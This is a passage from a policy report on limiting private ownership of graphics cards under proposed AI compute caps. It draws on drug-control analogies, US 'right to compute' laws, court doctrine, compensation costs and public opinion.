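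The comparison mostly works as a defence of what Plan A would do. Google would be like the pharmacy, and it has lawyers to handle the paperwork. Gamers would not be like the patients, because they could still buy cards without a licence. The comparison is much less reassuring as a defence of licences for graphics cards. Gamers would then be like the patients, since each purchase would be recorded in a database, but they would have no equivalent of a doctor to vouch for them.

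His contrast between Xanax factories and cocaine raids also suggests that the danger lies in searching the public for forbidden goods, since inspecting registered companies is routine. A ceiling of 16 H100-equivalents mostly requires inspections, but lowering it to one gaming card would require a great deal of searching.

### Where the analogies hold

The table compares the goods on four points that affect how well a control works.

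| Goods | Durable or consumed | Units needed for serious harm | Resale | Makers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold medicine | consumed | several packs | easy but often illegal | few for the ingredient |
| Explosives precursors | consumed | one purchase may be enough | easy | many |
| Drones | durable | one | easy and legal | one dominant, many small |
| 3D printers | durable | one | easy and legal | many, including hobbyists |
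| Controlled medicines | consumed | one prescription can harm a person | illegal | dozens |
| Graphics cards | durable | dozens to many thousands | easy and legal | three main designers |

A monthly purchase limit would be almost useless for graphics cards because they keep working for much longer than a month, whereas cold tablets bought last month have probably been used up. Someone allowed to buy two RTX 5090s a month would pass the MIRI ceiling in 19 months. The limit would have to apply to the total a person owns, which would again require recording every resale. However, police can confiscate a hidden cluster if they find it, while they can't recover a drug that people have already taken.

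The biggest difference between graphics cards and other controlled goods is the number of units needed, which makes graphics cards easier to control. A small methamphetamine laboratory needs only a few helpers to buy its medicine. If each person could own two RTX 5090s, a group would need 19 people to exceed the MIRI ceiling. Matching 100,000 H100s would take about 118,000 people, too many to keep the project secret. Limits per person therefore work well against large projects but badly against small ones. Because each buyer can supply only a few cards, a single evasion also does much less harm than with explosives, where one missed customer can kill dozens of people.

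If private sales stay legal and unrecorded, a licence covers only a card's first owner. But many students and low-income gamers rely on second-hand cards to get a decent computer, so a ban on private sales would hurt them most. The mark-up on cold medicine also shows that when purchases are limited, people who may buy start buying for those who want more.

The small number of chip makers is a reason to expect controls on graphics cards to work better than controls on cold medicine did. Dobkin and colleagues note that making pseudoephedrine takes a complex, large-scale industrial process, which is why governments thought they could control it. Advanced chips are far harder to make. Nvidia, AMD and Intel design nearly all graphics cards for PCs, and TSMC makes most of the chips. When the United States restricted cold medicine, Mexican methamphetamine producers replaced the lost supply within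 a few years and later switched to recipes that didn't need pseudoephedrine. Replacing TSMC would probably take longer, unless a country with its own chip industry stayed outside the agreement.

### Which design fits graphics cards

A limit on each sale would be the easiest measure to introduce. Shops could refuse to sell more than two high-end cards to a customer, as some already do during shortages. This would inconvenience few gamers and prevent bulk buying at a single shop. But the history of limits on cold medicine sales suggests that it would do little to stop an organised group, and linking the shops' records would create a database of gamers without solving that problem.

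A register of large holdings suits the danger better because it covers cards however their owners got them, including those bought before the rule. Most honest businesses above the ceiling would probably register, since a film studio or internet café has a reputation to lose. Dishonest owners would not, and the FAA's experience suggests officials wouldn't know how many they had missed.

Graphics cards are best controlled at the factory and among wholesalers, which does not require the production permits discussed earlier. Nvidia and the companies that build its cards would record each serial number and the first buyer of every bulk shipment. Distributors would sell in bulk only to registered customers, and both distributors and shops would report suspicious orders, as European chemical sellers do. A gamer buying one card would notice no change, because owners would have to register only if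 they went above the ceiling. Inspectors could compare the sales records with the owners' registrations to find shipments whose cards had disappeared.

The drug evidence supports this choice only weakly, since half of the wholesale rules in the 2025 review also failed. The better argument is that few companies make the chips and a dangerous project needs many of them. At November 2026 prices, 1,000 RTX 5090s cost $6.6 million, and someone who tried to buy that many through ordinary shops would attract attention. The buyer would more likely go to a distributor, whose records would show the sale.

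This design would not record the hundreds of millions of graphics cards already in use, or track new cards after their first owners sell them. Countries outside the agreement could supply unregistered cards. The design would also do little to stop someone from building a cluster only slightly above the ceiling. Thirty-eight RTX 5090s cost about $250,000, and a buyer could collect them gradually from shops and private sellers without placing an unusual order.

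That last gap would grow as algorithms improved. If they improved threefold each year, the rate assumed in the MIRI draft, five RTX 5090s would exceed the ceiling after two years. Wholesale records can't show that someone owns five cards. A government would then have to license individual buyers and record private sales, or accept that it could no longer enforce the ceiling.

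## Laws that protect private ownership of computers

Two American states, Montana and Arizona, have passed laws that limit the power of state or local officials to restrict how people use their own computers. Supporters call this a "right to compute", and Montana's version also protects ownership. Neither law could prevent Congress from limiting who may own powerful chips, but both could obstruct a city or county that tried.

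### Montana's act

The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) allows state or local officials to restrict people's freedom to own computing equipment or use it lawfully only if the restriction is "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". The governor signed the act on 16 April 2025, according to Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025).

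The act's broad definition of computational resources includes sensors and software, so a gaming card clearly qualifies. The act defines a compelling interest as one "of the highest order in protecting the public" that the government can't achieve by less restrictive means. It gives four examples, including fighting fraud and stopping nuisances from data centres, but allows others. An earlier draft limited these interests to "public health or safety", but the Montana Legislature removed that limit.

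In *New Hampshire HB 1124, The Right to Compute Act* (2026), NetChoice, a technology trade association, describes the same test in another state's bill as strict scrutiny. American courts apply strict scrutiny to, for example, laws that restrict speech because of its content. The government has to prove its case and often loses. Most economic regulations face a much easier test and only have to be a rational way to pursue a legitimate aim.

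The act applies to the state as well as its cities and counties, but it is an ordinary statute, so a later legislature could repeal it or write an exception for AI chips. The lawmakers also declared that the right follows from the property and free-speech clauses of Montana's constitution. If the courts agreed, the legislature couldn't remove the right by passing a statute.

### The model bill and the other states

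The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative group that writes model laws for state politicians, offers a nearly identical bill, the *Right to Compute Act*. It seems to be a copy of Montana's act rather than its source. ALEC's bill refers several times to "sections 1 through 7", which matches Montana's numbering but not its own. It also lists a risk policy for AI-controlled infrastructure as a compelling interest, but leaves out the part of Montana's act that requires such a policy. *Right to compute explained*, by Taylor Barkley and Bryce Chinault of the Abundance Institute, which supports these laws, credits Montana's act to the Frontier Institute, a think tank.

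Arizona's law is narrower. Under the Arizona Legislature's *Prohibition on regulation of using computational power*, a city or town may not restrict anyone from lawfully using computing power in a residence, including for AI. According to the Arizona House of Representatives' *HB 2342* summary, the ban also applies to counties. The state can still impose limits, and the law does not protect an internet café or a university. It began as a bill about spam calls, and the governor signed it two days after Montana's, according to FastDemocracy's *blockchain technology; regulation; computational power*.

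New Hampshire has considered two right-to-compute measures and enacted neither. In January 2026 its House rejected a constitutional amendment after a committee voted 17–0 against it, as the New Hampshire General Court's *Docket of CACR6* shows. Two months later the House passed an ordinary bill with the same aim, which a committee had backed 15–0, according to FastDemocracy's *relative to the right to compute*. The Senate sent that bill for further study in May, and it did not become law, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026).

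Three other states have considered bills without passing them:

- In Ohio, a House committee approved an amended bill on 10 June 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act*. The full House had not passed it by August.
- In South Carolina, a bill introduced in January 2026 was still in its first committee in June, according to LegiPlex's *South Carolina House Bill H4657*.
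- In Virginia, a committee postponed a bill to the next session in February, and LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) lists it as dead.

The *Ohio Right to Compute Act* is the only one of the three measures that expressly protects "possession" of computing equipment from state agencies and local governments. But it exempts the state legislature, which could still cap ownership.

### How a court might judge a ceiling

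No court appears to have applied Montana's test yet. One might have to if a Montana agency adopted the MIRI agreement's ceiling of 16 H100-equivalents and an animation studio over the limit, with 40 RTX PRO 6000s (about 20 H100-equivalents), sued.

The studio would first have to show that the rule restricts it, which should be easy if the rule makes the studio move its cards to a declared facility. The agency might reply that the artists could still use the cards remotely, but the act protects private ownership as well as use. A rule that only required the studio to register its cards might not count as a restriction.

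Preventing human extinction would surely be a compelling interest, but the agency would also have to show that the ceiling was "demonstrably necessary". Experts disagree about the danger. Sixteen H100s would need two to five years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, and developers have already used more than that to train models that anyone can download. A ceiling in Montana alone wouldn't stop someone from building the same cluster in Idaho.

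The studio could also argue that inspecting the cards where they are would be less restrictive than moving them. The agency's best answer is that an owner can switch from rendering to training AI overnight, between inspections. The studio would probably still win. The agency would have a better chance with a rule that let owners keep their chips where they are and required them to accept monitoring.

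A limit of one gaming card would almost certainly fail a legal challenge today. Two RTX 5090s would need about 76 years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, even at their full speed for ordinary training. The rule would affect many households, and the agency would struggle to explain why it couldn't use the less restrictive means of a higher limit.

Better algorithms could change that. If algorithms improve threefold each year, as the MIRI drafters assume, the case for limiting owners to one RTX 4090 would be about as strong in three and a half years as the case for limiting them to 16 H100s is now. The act therefore protects gamers only while their cards are too weak to justify a limit.

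### Federal laws and treaties

A national limit on computing power would override all these laws. The US Constitution makes federal statutes and treaties superior to state law, and Montana's act disclaims any effect on federal law. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the Supreme Court held that Congress's power over interstate trade allowed it to ban marijuana that patients grew at home for their own use, even though California allowed it. Chips that people buy from international companies have a much more obvious connection to interstate trade.

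Montana has already lost a similar dispute. In 2009 it declared that guns made and kept in the state were exempt from federal regulation, and in 2013 a federal appeals court held that federal law prevailed.

A treaty could also override state law, as the Supreme Court decided in 1920 in a case about migratory birds. But many treaties have no direct effect in American courts, so Congress would probably have to pass a statute to carry out something like the MIRI agreement. If Congress wanted the statute to cover home computers, it would need to say so clearly. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court refused to apply a law based on the chemical weapons treaty to a woman who had tried to poison her husband's lover, because Congress had not clearly said that the law covered such local crimes.

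Montana could still decline to help enforce a federal ceiling on computing power. In 1997 one of its sheriffs, Jay Printz, won a Supreme Court ruling that Congress can't order local officers to run background checks on gun buyers. Federal inspectors would then have to enforce the ceiling themselves, which would be manageable for large clusters but very difficult for gaming cards.

Federal policy currently leaves this area largely to the states. A December 2025 executive order by President Trump lists rules on "AI compute and data center infrastructure" among the state laws that the federal government should not override, according to Tech Policy Press' *Where state AI legislation stands half way into 2026* (2026).

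### When the government has to pay

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court applied this rule to raisins that officials had demanded from growers, and confirmed that movable goods have the same protection as land. The government would therefore almost certainly have to pay for any lawfully bought H100s it confiscated.

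A government that bans possession of a device may not have to compensate its owners. In 2020 a federal appeals court upheld Maryland's ban on bump stocks, devices that make a rifle fire faster, even though the state didn't pay existing owners. The court reasoned that the state hadn't taken the devices for itself or given them to anyone else. A court could also deny payment to owners of surplus H100s if the law let them choose how to get rid of the chips.

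Compulsory relocation falls between these cases. The owner of a cluster would keep title to the chips and could use them remotely, but would lose physical control of them. A claim for compensation looks stronger if the government runs the building than if the owner can choose a private data centre.

Remotely disabling a card with the kind of kill switch Nvidia opposes would make it useless to its owner. That resembles confiscation, but courts have sometimes let governments destroy dangerous property without paying for it. In 1928 the Supreme Court upheld a Virginia law under which officials cut down cedar trees that carried a disease harmful to apple orchards. Slowing a gaming card's matrix units would be even less likely to require payment, because the card would still play games and courts generally weigh the owner's loss of value and reasonable expectations.

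Compensation is normally the property's market value at the time the government takes it, regardless of what the owner paid. The table uses the 2025 price of a new H100 and the November 2026 American price of a new RTX 5090. Used chips might cost less.

| Chips bought back | Price each | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 8 H100s, to bring an owner of 24 down to 16 | $31,000 | $248,000 |
| 1,000 H100s | $31,000 | $31 million |
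| 100,000 H100s | $31,000 | $3.1 billion |
| 1 million H100s | $31,000 | $31 billion |
| 1 million RTX 5090s | $6,599 | $6.6 billion |

Enforcing the ceiling of 16 through a buyback would be cheap, because few owners would have to sell. If a thousand of them each had 24 H100s, buying the surplus would cost $248 million. Buying back gaming cards would cost far more. At an assumed average of $300, the world's roughly 300 million graphics cards would cost $90 billion, and most owners would then want to buy replacements.

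### Supporters and opponents

Most organised support for these laws comes from free-market groups. Americans for Prosperity's *AI Policy Reform Playbook* (2026) argues that the laws give digital tools the same protection as older kinds of property and attract entrepreneurs and investors. ALEC Action's *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute* emphasises the burden of proof. It says governments should concentrate on "tangible, evidence-based threats" and punish illegal conduct instead of regulating the technology. The laws also have some bipartisan support. Montana's senate passed its bill unanimously, according to the Mackinac Center's *Right to compute moves forward in other states* (2026).

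As an example of ownership limits, Barkley and Chinault describe officials telling a family to get special approval because its home server is too powerful. They also worry that hardware limits could force people to depend on large cloud companies, which is close to what the MIRI agreement's drafters intend for small clusters. They acknowledge that SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, set its computing thresholds to reach only the largest developers, but they object that it would have made lower thresholds easier to introduce later.

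Opponents of a compute cap would punish harmful conduct and leave computing capacity alone. That works for fraud, because a court can convict the offender and compensate the victim. It can't work for a disaster that kills everyone, so supporters of a cap want to act before training starts. The two sides therefore disagree mostly about whether such a disaster is likely enough to justify restrictions without an earlier example of the harm.

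Opponents of these laws have so far shown little interest in superintelligence. In *State Legislatures Attempt to Restrict Local Governments from Regulating AI* (2026), the Local Solutions Support Center (LSSC), which defends the powers of local governments, objects that most of the bills would set a very high legal standard for any local restriction on AI. The Mackinac Center reports that the opposing testimony in Ohio was about data centres' water use. Both objections suggest that these laws will matter in disputes over data centres sooner than in disputes over graphics cards.

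### What gamers and the public think

No published poll appears to have asked people about limits on owning chips. The closest surveys are about data centres. In May 2026 Gallup found that seven in ten Americans opposed building a data centre in their community, according to CalMatters' *Newsom Clamps Down on California Data Centers* (2026). A CBS News/YouGov poll found that opponents outnumbered supporters by more than two to one, according to CBS News' *California enacts data center laws giving communities more control over facilities*.

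These people don't necessarily support a compute cap. Many of them worry about electricity bills and water, and someone who opposes a data centre nearby may still want a fast gaming PC.

The evidence on hobbyists is anecdotal and comes from people who felt strongly enough to comment online. In one debate about Plan A, someone who had built a home computer from old server parts feared having to register the next one. They already avoid Nvidia's cards because of the mining limiter. Another had found that renting out an RTX 4070 for AI work would earn only a few dollars a month, and doubted that home PCs were worth restricting. A third commenter asked why the preferences of a few hobbyists should count for much if the alternative might be extinction.

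Some of the anger seems to come from a misunderstanding. One participant said that a forum had about 250 posts on whether Plan A would end home-built gaming PCs, and that roughly one of them pointed out that it wouldn't affect consumer cards. Another replied by quoting the plan's fallback measures for consumer chips.

### Which proposals leave ordinary owners alone

Someone with one gaming PC would lose nothing under some proposed compute caps but not under all of them, although defenders of caps often reply that owners of ordinary computers would lose nothing.

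| Proposal | Effect at the start | Possible later effect |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI agreement | none on owning the PC or running existing models | monitoring, if the ceiling falls far enough |
| Yudkowsky and Soares's limit of eight H100s | none | the same |
| Plan A | none | dearer or redesigned new cards from the mid-2030s |
| Earlier draft treaty with a threshold of 10²¹ FLOP | safeguards for running even small models, and a ban on large ones | more models covered, if the limits fall |
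| Krueger's plan to dismantle the supply chain | none on the existing PC | no comparable replacement when it wears out |
| American export controls | none in the United States, weaker new cards in China | more cards covered as they get faster |

The hobbyist with the home server proposed a different standard, under which people could run anything that an ordinary 120-volt outlet can power. The MIRI ceiling meets that standard today, because hardware at the ceiling, two servers with eight H100s each, draws 20,400 watts, more than eleven household circuits can supply. A single circuit can run a PC with two RTX 5090s, which would need monitoring after about 2.7 years if algorithms improved threefold a year and governments lowered the ceiling to match.
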